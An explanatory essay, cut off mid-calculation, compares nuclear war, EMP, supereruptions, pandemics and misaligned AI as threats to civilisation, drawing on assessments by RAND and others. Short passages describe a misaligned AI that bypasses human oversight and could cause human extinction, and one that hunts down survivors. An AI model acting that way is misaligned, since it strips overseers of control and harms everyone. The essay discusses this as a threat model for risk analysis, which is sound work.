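# Which global catastrophes could end civilisation: nuclear war, pandemics, electromagnetic pulse, supereruptions and misaligned AI compared

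## The scenarios, and what it means to end civilisation

A global catastrophe is an event that does serious harm to people across the world. The candidates that researchers discuss most include nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, the largest volcanic eruptions and artificial intelligence that escapes human control. Some of these could kill people almost everywhere. Others would ruin a region and leave billions alive elsewhere. Much of the disagreement about which of them could "end civilisation" is about whether the survivors' farms, power stations and governments would keep running.

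Researchers have not agreed on how bad a disaster must be to count as a global catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the academic literature, gives two thresholds. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited an early book on the subject, proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses the death of 10% of the world's population. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the higher threshold means at least 820 million deaths within a few years. The lower threshold includes the 1918 influenza and a number of wars and famines, all of which civilisation survived, so the higher one is more useful for asking what could end it.

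### Three outcomes

In the mildest outcome, hundreds of millions of people die but civilisation keeps working. Somewhere, states still collect taxes, ports still load grain and factories still make spare parts.

Civilisational collapse is the lasting, worldwide loss of the states, industry, trade and large-scale farming that support most people now alive. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, defines it more loosely as a fairly rapid social and political breakdown, generally with mass death, economic decline and the disintegration of governments. That definition would also cover a breakdown that was temporary or confined to one country.

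Extinction is the death of every human being, though some forecasting surveys count any fall below 5,000 people. (The term "existential risk" is wider again, since many authors stretch it to cover permanent dystopias in which plenty of people are alive.)

These outcomes differ widely in how many people survive. If a catastrophe kills a share *d* of 8.2 billion people, 8.2 billion × (1 − *d*) remain.

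| Share killed | Dead | Alive | Roughly as many as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 820 million | 7.38 billion | the world in the mid-2010s |
| 50% | 4.1 billion | 4.1 billion | the world in the mid-1970s |
| 90% | 7.38 billion | 820 million | the world in the eighteenth century |
| 99% | 8.118 billion | 82 million | Germany today |
| 99.99% | 8.199 billion | 820,000 | one mid-sized city |

A catastrophe that killed 99% of humanity would leave 82 million people alive, which is 16,400 times the 5,000 in the forecasters' definition of extinction. Each extra nine in the death rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the number of survivors by ten. To leave only 5,000, a catastrophe would have to kill about 99.99994% of humanity.

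The table doesn't show whether civilisation would survive each scenario, because that depends on who dies and what they leave behind. Suppose half of humanity dies. If the deaths fall evenly, every power station and hospital loses half its staff at once. If they fall on half the countries, the other half keep their people and machinery but lose their trading partners. History offers little guidance on which is worse, but it does show that a high death rate need not mean collapse. The Black Death killed somewhere between a quarter and a half of medieval Europe, and European civilisation carried on. Willis and colleagues treat mortality alone as an inadequate measure, since an event with few deaths could still wreck governments and economies. Many more people might then die indirectly, from hunger, cold or failed services, rather than directly from blast, infection or ash.

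The claim that a catastrophe would end civilisation needs different evidence from the claim that it would kill everyone. The first requires showing that farming, industry and government would fail nearly everywhere and not recover. For the second, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the catastrophe has to kill virtually everyone across the whole range of environments people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce (below what biologists call the minimum viable population). People also have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time. A researcher can accept one claim and reject the other. The RAND study reports that Alan Robock, who has spent decades modelling nuclear winter, thinks a severe one would leave no civilisation but probably not make humans extinct.

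The two claims are connected, because survivors of a collapse could no longer deflect an asteroid and might inherit nuclear material or stocks of pathogens. Nobody knows how often collapse would lead to extinction and how often to recovery. Willis and colleagues have high confidence that extinction is permanent, medium confidence in what they know about recovery from a catastrophe, and low confidence about the paths into and out of collapse. They add that low confidence does not mean low probability.

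### Five scenarios

In a large nuclear war, states explode hundreds or thousands of warheads on one another's cities, bases and industry. Blast, heat, radiation and fallout kill people at the targets and downwind. The fires may also lift enough soot into the stratosphere to block sunlight and cool the planet, an effect called nuclear winter. Willis and colleagues estimate that such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly.

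A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (EMP) is a burst of electromagnetic energy from a nuclear weapon exploding far above the ground. It poses little direct risk to living things, but a single pulse can cover a continent-sized area and damage microelectronics and electric grids.

A supereruption ejects at least 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, a magnitude of 8 on the volcanic explosivity index and at least 100 times the size of the 1991 Pinatubo eruption. Currents of hot gas and rock destroy everything near the volcano, and ash falls over a far larger region. Sulphur gas forms particles in the stratosphere that can cause a volcanic winter, cooling the whole planet for up to about three years.

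A pandemic can start naturally, like the 1918 influenza, which killed between 1% and 5% of the world's people. It can also start with an engineered pathogen, a disease agent deliberately altered or built to spread or kill more than natural ones do. Such a pathogen might be released in an attack or escape in a laboratory accident.

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. This scenario also requires the system to surpass people at planning and strategy. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes how such a system might treat human oversight as an obstacle and bypass it. It might then, for example, modify the Earth's environment on a vast scale, causing human extinction because it is indifferent to whether people survive.

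### How harm reaches people

The first deaths matter less to this comparison than whatever carries the harm outward from them. There are five main routes.

Direct force kills only people who are close to it. The largest pyroclastic deposit that Willis and colleagues list, from an eruption in Colorado 28 million years ago, covers up to 31,000 square kilometres, about 0.02 per cent of the Earth's land. A thermonuclear weapon that explodes at ground level can spread lethal fallout over many thousands of square miles. Killing everyone by direct force alone would therefore take a great many explosions in different places.

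A changed atmosphere has no such limit. Particles in the stratosphere circulate over a hemisphere or the entire globe for years, so even a country that took no part in the war gets less sunlight. Most of the damage comes from lost harvests, and its severity depends on how much soot or sulphate goes up, how high it rises, and what people were growing underneath it. A country may therefore be able to survive the effect, even though no one can leave the affected area.

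A catastrophe can harm people by disrupting the shared systems they depend on, such as electricity, fuel, fertiliser, shipping and payments. US officials call this systemic risk, where the failure of one component spreads through everything connected to it. An EMP does nearly all its harm this way. How widely people are harmed depends heavily on how they live. A family that grows its own food without buying supplies loses much less than one in a high-rise flat. It also depends on whether the failed systems are regional or global, and on how long repairs take.

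Contagion works differently because infected people spread it themselves. An outbreak that begins in one city can reach every continent without any further effort from whoever or whatever started it. Distance protects people only until someone infected crosses it. But the disease needs contact to spread, so isolated or well-prepared groups have a chance that they would not have under a darkened sky.

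The last route is pursuit by an agent that adapts. If survivors stood in the way of its goal, a sufficiently capable AI system could in principle locate their bunker or island and try another method when one failed. Cold and viruses cannot search for survivors in this way. Human armies have pursued people, but soldiers have their own reasons to stop. Whether any AI system could do this is an open question. If one could, remoteness would lose much of its value as a defence, although it works at least partly against everything else here.

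Most of the scenarios cause harm by more than one route. Nuclear war and supereruptions combine direct force, a changed atmosphere and the loss of systems. A pandemic spreads by contagion, then breaks systems when the people who run them are sick, dead or afraid to come to work. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a "wildfire" scenario by Gopal and colleagues in which disease disrupts food, water, power and law enforcement together. Misaligned AI is hard to classify because it could cause harm by any of these routes, including by spreading a pathogen.

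### The US government's assessment

In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to coordinate an assessment of these risks and use it in planning for the civilian population. They asked for help from a research centre that RAND runs for the department, and the centre produced *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. The report covers six hazards: artificial intelligence, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The Act calls for an update at least every ten years, but Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*, considers that interval much too long.

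The nuclear chapter covers EMP as one effect of a weapon that explodes at high altitude. EMP is not one of the six, and the chapter gives no separate estimate of how many people it might kill.

Willis and colleagues reviewed published research and compared the hazards by deaths, damage to ecosystems, damage to societies and the loss of human capabilities, considering mostly direct effects. They did not base the comparison on probabilities because the evidence could not support estimates for several of the hazards. The table below condenses their summary table.

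| Hazard | Worst consequences | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Amplifies other risks, destabilises society, may disempower humans | Deeply uncertain | Little data, little rigorous modelling |
| Asteroid or comet | Global ecological damage, possible extinction | Global devastation about every 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observation |
| Nuclear war | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths, billions of indirect ones, possible extinction | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
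| Climate change | Death, disruption, degraded ecosystems | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good on near-term temperature, uncertain on tipping points |
| Pandemic | Mass illness and death, social and economic disruption | Human behaviour raises it | Strong that natural pandemics will increase, thin on engineered ones |
| Supervolcano | Environmental damage, then instability and deaths | About once in 15,000 years | Good on regional effects, limited on global ones |

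Two of the summary's six rows mention extinction, but the pandemic and AI rows do not. Many people who worry about extinction would expect nearly the reverse. The nuclear row also leaves out a condition from the full chapter, where Willis and colleagues conclude that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction unless someone designs and uses weapons for that purpose. The cautious wording on AI and engineered pathogens reflects how little evidence there was in 2024 as much as any judgement that the danger is small. For climate change, which is not one of the five scenarios compared here, Willis and colleagues found no published study in which a single event kills a quarter of the world's population, about 2 billion people.

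The assessment also plots the hazards in a figure by the geographic extent of their consequences and the quality of the evidence about them. Some hazards appear twice. There are separate entries for the local effects of a caldera eruption and the global atmospheric effects of a supervolcano, for natural and intentional pandemics, and for "unaligned" artificial general intelligence (a system with broad, human-level or better abilities) and AI's influence on existing risks. The accompanying text includes global nuclear war and the largest supervolcanoes among the hazards that could affect all countries and all people. AI could transform civilisation globally too, but Willis and colleagues call its advances poorly defined and poorly understood.

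The figure's placements are qualitative judgements. Extent also differs from severity. A volcanic winter that lowers harvests in every country and a pandemic that kills everyone who catches it are both global. The figure can help show which hazards cross borders, but not how many people would survive or what systems they could still run.

There are three competing views on how to fill that gap. The first is that war strikes its targets, so even a very large nuclear exchange would spare most countries and leave most people alive in working societies. The second is that countries now depend so heavily on one another, and on a shared atmosphere, that the ruin of some would bring down the rest. The third is that only pathogens and misaligned AI could reach everyone, because only they can follow people wherever they go.

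## The case that war strikes its targets and leaves most people alive

Some people think a nuclear war would spare most countries because governments at war kill as a means to an end, such as making an enemy surrender, give up territory or stop shooting. A government also has a limited number of warheads and will want to keep some in reserve to deter whoever is left. A warhead used on Lagos or Lima would do nothing to disarm Russia or the United States. So the strikes should hit a few countries, and mostly bases, ports, factories and cities within them.

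Suppose the largest plausible war drew in the United States, Canada, the whole of Europe including Russia, Turkey, China, Japan and South Korea. About 2.8 billion people, a third of humanity, live there. If they all died, 5.4 billion people would still be alive in countries that nobody had attacked, including India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil.

Even people who worry a great deal about extinction tend to agree that a nuclear war fought with current arsenals is very unlikely to cause it directly. Shulman (2020) accepts this in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, but has doubts about future arsenals.

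The world wars fit this pattern. The First World War killed about 20 million people out of 1.8 billion, or roughly 1% of the world's population. The Second killed 70 to 85 million out of 2.3 billion, or between 3% and 4%. Both fall well short of the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe, but losses were far heavier in some countries than in others. In the Second World War, the Soviet Union lost about one person in seven, while Sweden and Switzerland lost almost nobody. Deaths in the Paraguayan War of 1864–70 were even more concentrated. It may have killed more than half of Paraguay's people (the estimates are very uncertain) and hardly anyone outside the four countries that fought it.

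But no side in those wars had thousands of nuclear weapons. Whether the pattern would hold today depends on how many of these weapons exist and how much each can destroy.

### How much land the warheads could cover

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) put the world total at 12,187 nuclear warheads at the start of 2026 in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running tally for the Federation of American Scientists. Russia has 5,420, the United States 5,042, China 620, France 370, Britain 225, India 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60. These figures are estimates, because most of these governments publish almost nothing about their arsenals.

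Only some of the warheads are ready to fire. About 9,745 are in military stockpiles, and the rest are retired and awaiting dismantlement. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Kristensen and Korda (2026) count 4,012 warheads on missiles or at air bases, of which 2,100 to 2,200 are on high alert.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists about 2,020 warheads for Russia's intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles. Roughly three-quarters of them have an estimated yield of 100 kilotons, equivalent to 100,000 tons of TNT. Some of the others have yields of 500 to 800 kilotons.

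FEMA's *Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation* puts the outer edge of "moderate" damage from a 100-kiloton explosion near the ground at 2¼ miles, or 3.6 kilometres. Moderate is a planner's word. Within that distance the blast destroys most wooden houses, overturns cars and brings down some larger buildings. A circle of that radius covers π × 3.62² ≈ 41 square kilometres. For all 12,187 warheads:

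12,187 × 41.2 km² ≈ 502,000 km²

That is about the size of Spain, and 0.34% of the Earth's 149 million square kilometres of land. It is an overestimate, because it counts every warhead, including the retired ones, as arriving and working, with no overlap between circles. In a real war many circles would overlap, because planners assign more than one warhead to an important target.

Under a FEMA rule of thumb, a warhead with ten times the yield has only twice the destructive range, so it destroys about four times the area. Ten 100-kiloton warheads therefore wreck more ground than a single one-megaton (1,000-kiloton) warhead. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, gives 7.0 kilometres as the distance at which the blast wave from a one-megaton air burst still exceeds normal air pressure by 5 pounds per square inch (psi), enough to destroy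 a typical house.

| Warheads | Yield of each | Land covered | Share of all land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,745 (usable, 2026) | 100 kilotons | 401,000 km² | 0.27% |
| 12,187 (total, 2026) | 100 kilotons | 502,000 km² | 0.34% |
| 12,187 | 1 megaton | 1.9 million km² | 1.3% |
| 70,300 (peak, 1986) | 100 kilotons | 2.9 million km² | 1.9% |
| 70,300 | 1 megaton | 10.8 million km² | 7.3% |

Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,300 weapons in 1986. Even if every weapon had a higher yield than it really did, those arsenals could not have flattened a tenth of the world's land.

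### How many people live on it

The area destroyed is a poor guide to the number of people killed. Land has an average of 55 people per square kilometre, and most of it is desert, forest, ice or fields. Cities have roughly 5,000 per square kilometre, about ninety times as many. An attacker who wanted to kill people could target the most crowded 0.34% of land.

*The Effects of Nuclear War* describes a shortcut that some studies use to estimate deaths, which is to count the people inside the 5-psi ring. The count is roughly right if about as many people survive inside the ring as die outside it. FEMA's 3.6 kilometres is slightly more than the radius of that ring for a 100-kiloton warhead. At 5,000 people per square kilometre, each warhead that hits a city then kills about 206,000 people (41.2 square kilometres × 5,000).

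| Warheads that hit cities | Dead | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 206 million | 2.5% |
| 4,012 (all deployed) | 830 million | 10% |
| 9,745 (all usable) | 2.0 billion | 24% |
| 12,187 (all, including retired) | 2.5 billion | 31% |

The estimated deaths are proportional to the assumed population density. The crowded centres of Mumbai or Dhaka hold several times as many people per square kilometre. American suburbs hold far fewer, so a warhead there might kill 40,000. Fire adds more uncertainty because burns and spreading fires can kill people beyond the zone of heavy blast damage, and FEMA says that fires after a nuclear explosion in a modern city "are not well understood".

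The bottom row assumes that every nuclear state co-operates to bomb the world's cities, one warhead at a time, without wasting any. No war plan resembles this. Even then, about 5.7 billion people would survive the explosions, or more than 3 billion if fire doubled the toll. Blast and heat could therefore kill a horrifying number of people directly, but nowhere near enough to cause extinction.

The countries fighting an actual war would aim many of their warheads at missile silos, airfields and submarine bases, and the cities they hit would be each other's. RAND's assessment puts direct deaths in the hundreds of millions, which is consistent with one or two thousand warheads landing on or near cities. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment gave estimates that a full exchange would kill 35% to 77% of Americans and 20% to 40% of Soviet citizens. The top of both ranges adds up to about 265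 million deaths, or 6% of the world's population at the time.

If all 4,012 deployed warheads hit cities, they would be enough to pass the 10% threshold within days. The Second World War took six years to reach less than half of that, so the calculation undermines the version of the argument in which nuclear war is merely a larger war.

### Fallout

How far radiation spreads from a nuclear explosion depends first on the height of the explosion.

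In a ground burst, the fireball touches the surface and sucks up thousands of tons of dirt. The radioactive remains of the bomb condense on the dirt and fall back as fallout. According to FEMA, the most dangerous grains are often about the size of fine sand or table salt, and they land within the first few hours, typically within tens of miles downwind. In an air burst, the fireball doesn't touch the ground, so the remains have no dirt to stick to and form microscopic particles instead. These stay up for days or months and lose most of their radioactivity before landing, although rain can wash some out early and create a hot spot.

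Hiroshima and Nagasaki were air bursts. *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, an international scientific review from the 1980s, gives estimates of the largest doses that survivors accumulated from fallout and other lingering radiation: about 13 rads at Hiroshima and 42 to 129 rads at Nagasaki. It takes about 400 rads over a short period to kill half the people exposed. (Many victims did get radiation sickness, but from the initial burst of radiation.)

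Military planners have reasons to use both air bursts and surface bursts. An air burst spreads moderate blast over a larger area, which suits factories and other spread-out targets. Destroying a concrete missile silo takes extreme pressure in one spot, which requires a surface burst. The worst fallout would therefore fall on people living downwind of missile fields and buried command posts.

Who is exposed to fallout depends on the wind. *The Effects of Nuclear War* maps the fallout plume from a one-megaton ground burst in Detroit with a steady 15-mile-an-hour wind. A wind from the southwest carries the plume into Canada, while one from the northwest brings Cleveland enough fallout to cause acute radiation sickness in anyone who neither leaves nor shelters.

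Fallout also weakens quickly. For each sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, its intensity drops about tenfold:

| Time after the explosion | Dose rate at one spot |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 rads per hour |
| 7 hours | 100 |
| 49 hours | 10 |
| 2 weeks | about 1 |

The starting figure is only an example. A person standing outdoors at that spot would absorb a fatal dose in well under an hour, while someone in a good basement with two weeks of food and water could survive. But strontium-90 and caesium-137 stay radioactive for decades, and the inner part of the Detroit plume would take about ten years to meet peacetime safety standards. If a warhead hit a nuclear power station, the fallout would decay more slowly and could keep people in shelters for months, though it would not spread much further than usual.

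The same decay protects distant countries. A particle carried at 15 miles an hour needs almost nine days to travel 5,000 kilometres. By then its radiation has dropped to about one six-hundredth of its level an hour after the explosion, the heavier grains have fallen, and the wind has spread the rest thinly. *Residual Nuclear Radiation and Fallout*, a chapter of the US government's handbook on weapon effects, concludes that most of the fallout arriving after the first day poses no immediate danger to health, though it may be a long-term hazard.

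The southern hemisphere has further advantages because all nine nuclear states are in the north and air mixes slowly across the equator. A few warheads might hit Australia, which hosts American intelligence facilities. South America and southern Africa probably would not be hit, and their people would face some extra cancers over the following decades rather than radiation sickness. But only about an eighth of humanity lives south of the equator. Most of the people counted as survivors in this argument live in northern countries that stay out of the war, and some of those countries, such as India, border likely targets.

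The limit on direct deaths is also weakest for fallout. According to NUKEMAP, an online simulator of nuclear explosions, a one-megaton ground burst produces more than 100 rads per hour over roughly 8,000 square kilometres. For 12,187 warheads, that comes to about 97 million square kilometres, two-thirds of all land. With a more realistic yield of 100 kilotons, the area per warhead shrinks to around a tenth, and the total to about 6.5% of all land. That area could still include a large share of humanity if an attacker chose targets for that purpose, used only ground bursts and had favourable winds, and if people stayed outdoors. No military aim calls for any of this, but deaths from fallout are limited mostly by the lack of motive and by shelter, and much less by the number of warheads.

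### Wars that aim at everyone

The premise that attackers want their enemies to submit is false for some wars. Nazi Germany set out to kill Europe's Jews whether or not they surrendered. It murdered about 6 million, some two-thirds of all the Jews in Europe, and kept assigning trains and guards to the task while it was losing the war. In Rwanda in 1994, militias and the victims' neighbours killed most of the country's Tutsi in about a hundred days, largely with machetes, and surrender did not save them either.

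Both genocides happened on territory that the killers controlled, and both ended when another army took that territory. To exterminate humanity this way, a government would first have to conquer the world. Nuclear weapons can kill people without control of the ground, which is the real reason to take the objection seriously. But each warhead can do this in only one place, so the number of warheads limits how many places can be hit.

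Neutral countries may not be safe either. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear planning, recalled in *The Doomsday Machine* that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff expected their 1961 war plan to kill around 600 million people, nearly a fifth of the world's population at the time. Roughly 100 million of those would have died in neutral countries from fallout drifting across borders. The plan also called for bombing China whether or not it had joined the war. The officers who drew up the plan wanted to win a war, not to exterminate anyone, but the expected deaths did not stop them. The claim that only belligerents suffer is therefore too strong, though it is still defensible to claim that harm to neutrals falls off with distance.

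### Whether wars have a maximum size

The sizes of past wars provide another test of the argument. Several researchers have fitted a power law to the number of battle deaths per war, in which the probability of a war with *x* deaths is proportional to *x*^−α, where α is a constant estimated from the data. Published estimates of α range from 1.35 to 1.74 and average 1.6. At 1.6, a war twice as deadly is about a third as likely, since 2^1.6 ≈ 3.

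That is a slow decline. When α is below 2, the formula has no finite average, so a single future war could kill more people than all the earlier ones combined. In *Only the Dead*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller estimated that a new war would have a 1 in 200 chance of becoming at least twice as bad as the Second World War, and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people. Wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths have broken out about once every two years, which would mean 37 more by 2100. The chance that at least one of them is at least twice as bad as the Second World War is then 1 − 0.995^37, or about 17%. The chance that one kills everyone is 1 − 0.9997^37, or about 1.1%.

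The 17% deserves some attention, but the 1.1% is hard to believe. It comes from extending a curve far past the last data point, to a war that would kill about thirty times as large a share of the world as the Second World War did. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman compared several curves in 2009 and found no reason to prefer the power law, and some of the alternatives make enormous wars much rarer. The data also count battle deaths, which means combatants, so 8 billion deaths would require everyone alive to be a soldier and the last of them to keep fighting after nearly everyone else had died.

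Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky argued in 2004 that the very largest wars are rarer than a power law predicts. They suggested that public opposition grows as a war draws in more people, and that a big enough war becomes too complicated to run. The first explanation works badly for a nuclear exchange, which could be over before opposition had time to form. The second may not apply either, because missile crews can launch without a supply line.

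The statistics show no sign of a limit on how many people a war could kill, but we would hardly expect them to with so few large wars to study. For a war fought with today's nuclear weapons, the number of weapons is better evidence, and it does imply a limit. No similar count exists for a war that includes engineered pathogens.

### If the arsenals grew again

The ceiling is calculated from the number of warheads, so it rises or falls with that number. Shulman points out that the world has already had more than 70,000 warheads and is far richer now than it was then. He puts the full cost of an intercontinental missile at 50 to 100 million dollars. In the 1950s and 1960s the United States spent about a tenth of its GDP on the military, against about a thirtieth when he wrote. If it returned to a tenth and spent half of that on nuclear weapons, it would have about 1 trillion dollars a year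 for them, enough for 20,000 missiles a year at the lower price. China could do something similar. With several warheads on each missile, a decade of spending at this rate would produce millions of warheads.

A million 100-kiloton warheads could cover 41 million square kilometres, or 28% of all land, which is more than all the cities and cropland on Earth combined. With that many warheads, we could no longer assume that most people would survive because they live away from the targets.

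No government is doing anything like this. Kristensen and Korda estimate that usable stockpiles grew by roughly 130 warheads in the year to January 2026. At that pace, returning to 70,000 would take more than four centuries. Current programmes also suggest that missiles would cost more and arrive later than Shulman assumes. America's new Sentinel missile is at least four years late and about 81% over its original cost, and Russia's Sarmat is more than eight years behind schedule. A country arming in earnest might do better, as the superpowers did in the 1950s, but the build-up would take years and everyone would see it.

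But the number of warheads available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year running, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, but far fewer warheads to put on them.

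The design of the warheads matters as well as their number, and Shulman notes that a different composition could greatly increase the radiation. In the 1950s the physicist Leo Szilard warned about hydrogen bombs wrapped in cobalt. Their fallout would contain cobalt-60, which takes about five years to lose half its radioactivity, so sheltering in a basement for two weeks would not be enough. The owner of such a bomb wouldn't need a missile, because it could be set off at home and the wind would spread the fallout. Ordinary warheads serve any military purpose better, and there is no public evidence that any state has deployed cobalt bombs in numbers. RAND's exception for weapons designed to cause extinction would cover them.

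If countries used their 2026 nuclear arsenals for any plausible military aim, most of humanity would survive the explosions and the fallout. The 5.4 billion people in countries that were not attacked would still face soot from the burning cities and the loss of trade with the destroyed countries.

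## The case that damage to some countries would bring down the rest

In the war imagined above, 5.4 billion people live in countries that nobody attacks. Their farms and hospitals are intact, but many farms depend on potash from Canada or Russia, and many hospitals on medicines from Europe or China. People who expect collapse to spread think these countries could still collapse within a year or two, as they run out of things they don't make.

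### How an unattacked country could fail

A few countries produce many essential goods. China, the United States, India, Russia and Brazil grow most of the world's wheat, maize, rice and soybeans (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, 2025). Trade can be even more concentrated. The United States and Brazil supplied over 70% of soybean exports, and China bought 56% of imports (*Identifying the community structure of the international food-trade multi network*, 2017). Canada, Russia and Belarus mine roughly two-thirds of the world's potash, a fertiliser ingredient. Brazil would escape the bombs in a nuclear war, but it imports more than four-fifths of its fertiliser.

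The world depends on a few countries for some medicines and machines. Three companies make most of the world's insulin, largely in Europe and the United States. India supplies much of the world with cheap generic drugs, but buys around 70% of the active ingredients from China. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced microchips, using machines that only one company, in the Netherlands, can build.

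Stocks would delay shortages for a while. *The Largest Crop Production Shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026) notes that food stocks rarely last longer than a year. Most companies keep much smaller stocks of other goods, because holding them costs money.

Governments would probably make the shortage worse by protecting their own people. Suppose a country harvests 100 tonnes of grain, eats 80 and exports 20. If the harvest falls by 10% and the government keeps the usual 80 tonnes at home, exports halve to 10 tonnes. If the harvest falls by 20%, exports stop. In general, if a country exports a share *e* of its harvest and loses a share *y*, its exports fall by a fraction *y*/*e* until they reach zero.

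Other exporters may then impose bans too. *International crop trade networks* (2019), a model of trade in four crops among 176 countries, found rice especially prone to such cascades. Something similar happened in 2007–08, when India, Vietnam and others restricted exports, importers panicked, and the price of rice roughly tripled in a few months, even though the world's harvest had not failed.

Even a willing seller needs a way to get paid and a ship to carry the grain, and both often depend on institutions inside the war zone. About half of world trade is priced in dollars, and banks settle many of those payments in New York. SWIFT, the Belgian co-operative that carries messages between banks, has its data centres in the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland. A dozen mutual insurers, mostly European, cover about 90% of ocean-going tonnage, and many ports turn away uninsured ships.

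By this stage, people in an importing country's cities are hungry, and its government's income is shrinking because it collects less in customs duties and company taxes. If the government can't pay police and soldiers in money that still buys food, some of them will go home and others will take food for themselves. This last step, from hunger to the loss of the state, has the least evidence behind it.

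### What NTI, Pugwash and the National Academies conclude

In October 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, published *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a white paper by Nick Ritchie, a professor of international security at the University of York. The paper brings together research on systemic risk, cascading disasters, the collapse of civilisations and the links between climate and conflict. Ritchie argues that modern systems for food, water, energy, trade, finance and government are tightly linked and built for efficiency rather than resilience. Even a "limited" nuclear exchange could therefore cause soaring food prices, water and power failures, and economic shocks far from any explosion, when people most needed a working government.

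Research on other disasters can make this mechanism believable, but we can't use it to estimate how many countries would fail. NTI acknowledged in a 2025 paper on the economic effects of nuclear use that there are only two cases to learn from, both from 80 years ago. Researchers published more than 30 studies of those effects between the 1950s and the 1980s and few since, according to a summary of the 2025 paper in the Brazilian magazine Exame, *O que aconteceria na economia se uma bomba nuclear fosse usada?* (2026). The older studies treated recovery as a race to restore production before survivors used up their stocks. Oil refining was a particular worry because it is so concentrated that a small attack could wipe out all of a country's capacity.

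Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that has campaigned on nuclear weapons since the 1950s, reached a conclusion similar to Ritchie's. It helped organise a one-day meeting of scientists, lawyers and officials in June 2026. Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) describes nuclear use as a "global systems crisis" rather than a local military event. Speakers expected supplies of medicines, vaccines and medical equipment to be disrupted for several years. One warned that a colder climate would freeze ports that have never needed icebreakers, so food shipments could fail to arrive.

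The organisers had started from the premise that military doctrine alone cannot explain nuclear risk, and that public health and food security must inform planning. Agreement among the people they invited is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem. Two presentations used models, but these covered crops and fisheries in the Nordic region, not world trade. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), the collection that followed in November, develops the workshop's discussions from the perspectives of several disciplines and regions. Its stated purpose is to bring the science into policy.

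The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is more cautious. It agrees that even a limited exchange might have effects that spread through trade and finance, but says that nobody yet has the data or models to predict the social outcome of a given war. Most economic models assume that markets stay near equilibrium and that people adapt gradually, so they are no use for a world that suddenly loses its main ports.

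### Models of lost inputs and lost trade

Parts of the chain do have numbers. Mörsdorf (2021), in *Simulating Potential Yield If Industry Is Disabled*, fitted a statistical model of the yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, then used it to estimate the harvest after a worldwide industrial breakdown. Yields fell by 10% to 30% in the first year, while farmers still had some fertiliser and fuel, and by 34% to 43% once those ran out. Industrialised regions lost the most and Africa less. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, later developed this work. ALLFED's *Catastrophic risks to food* puts the worst loss of staple food from a total industrial collapse at 48%. (ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, is a research group that studies how to feed people after catastrophes.)

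Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Sri Lanka in 2021, when the government banned imports of synthetic fertiliser and pesticides for about half a year. The country's rice output in 2022 was roughly 40% below the year before, which is close to Mörsdorf's range, though a fuel shortage also contributed.

Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues then estimated how such losses would affect trade. They took 2022 trade in the same four crops and cut each country's exports by the percentage its harvest had fallen. When industry failed everywhere, most countries lost 25% to 50% of their food imports. With crop losses from the cooling that might follow a war between India and Pakistan, most lost 50% to 100%, mainly because the cold hit the biggest exporters.

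The model assumes that a country that loses 30% of its harvest still exports 70% of the usual amount. In practice, the country might ban exports and ship nothing, in which case the model understates the harm to importers. But the model also overstates that harm by ruling out new trading links, so importers can never find another supplier. It leaves out payments, insurance and damaged ports altogether.

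Mörsdorf's larger losses also assume that production of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel stops everywhere, which is more extreme than the war considered here. Morocco could still mine phosphate, and the Gulf states could still make nitrogen fertiliser and pump oil, if they could get the spare parts. Her figures are therefore best treated as an upper limit. They also come from a small group of researchers, since Jehn and David Denkenberger, both at ALLFED, co-wrote both the later crop paper and the trade model.

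### A worked example: Egypt

Egypt has about 115 million people and is one of the world's largest wheat importers. It uses about 20 million tonnes of wheat a year, of which it grows about 9 million and imports about 11 million, or 55%. Most of the imports come from Russia, Ukraine, Romania and France, which are all at war in this scenario. Suppose Egypt has 4 million tonnes in storage when these countries stop selling.

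The stocks last for as long as they can fill the gap between use and supply:

4 ÷ (20 − 9) ≈ 0.36 years, or a little over four months

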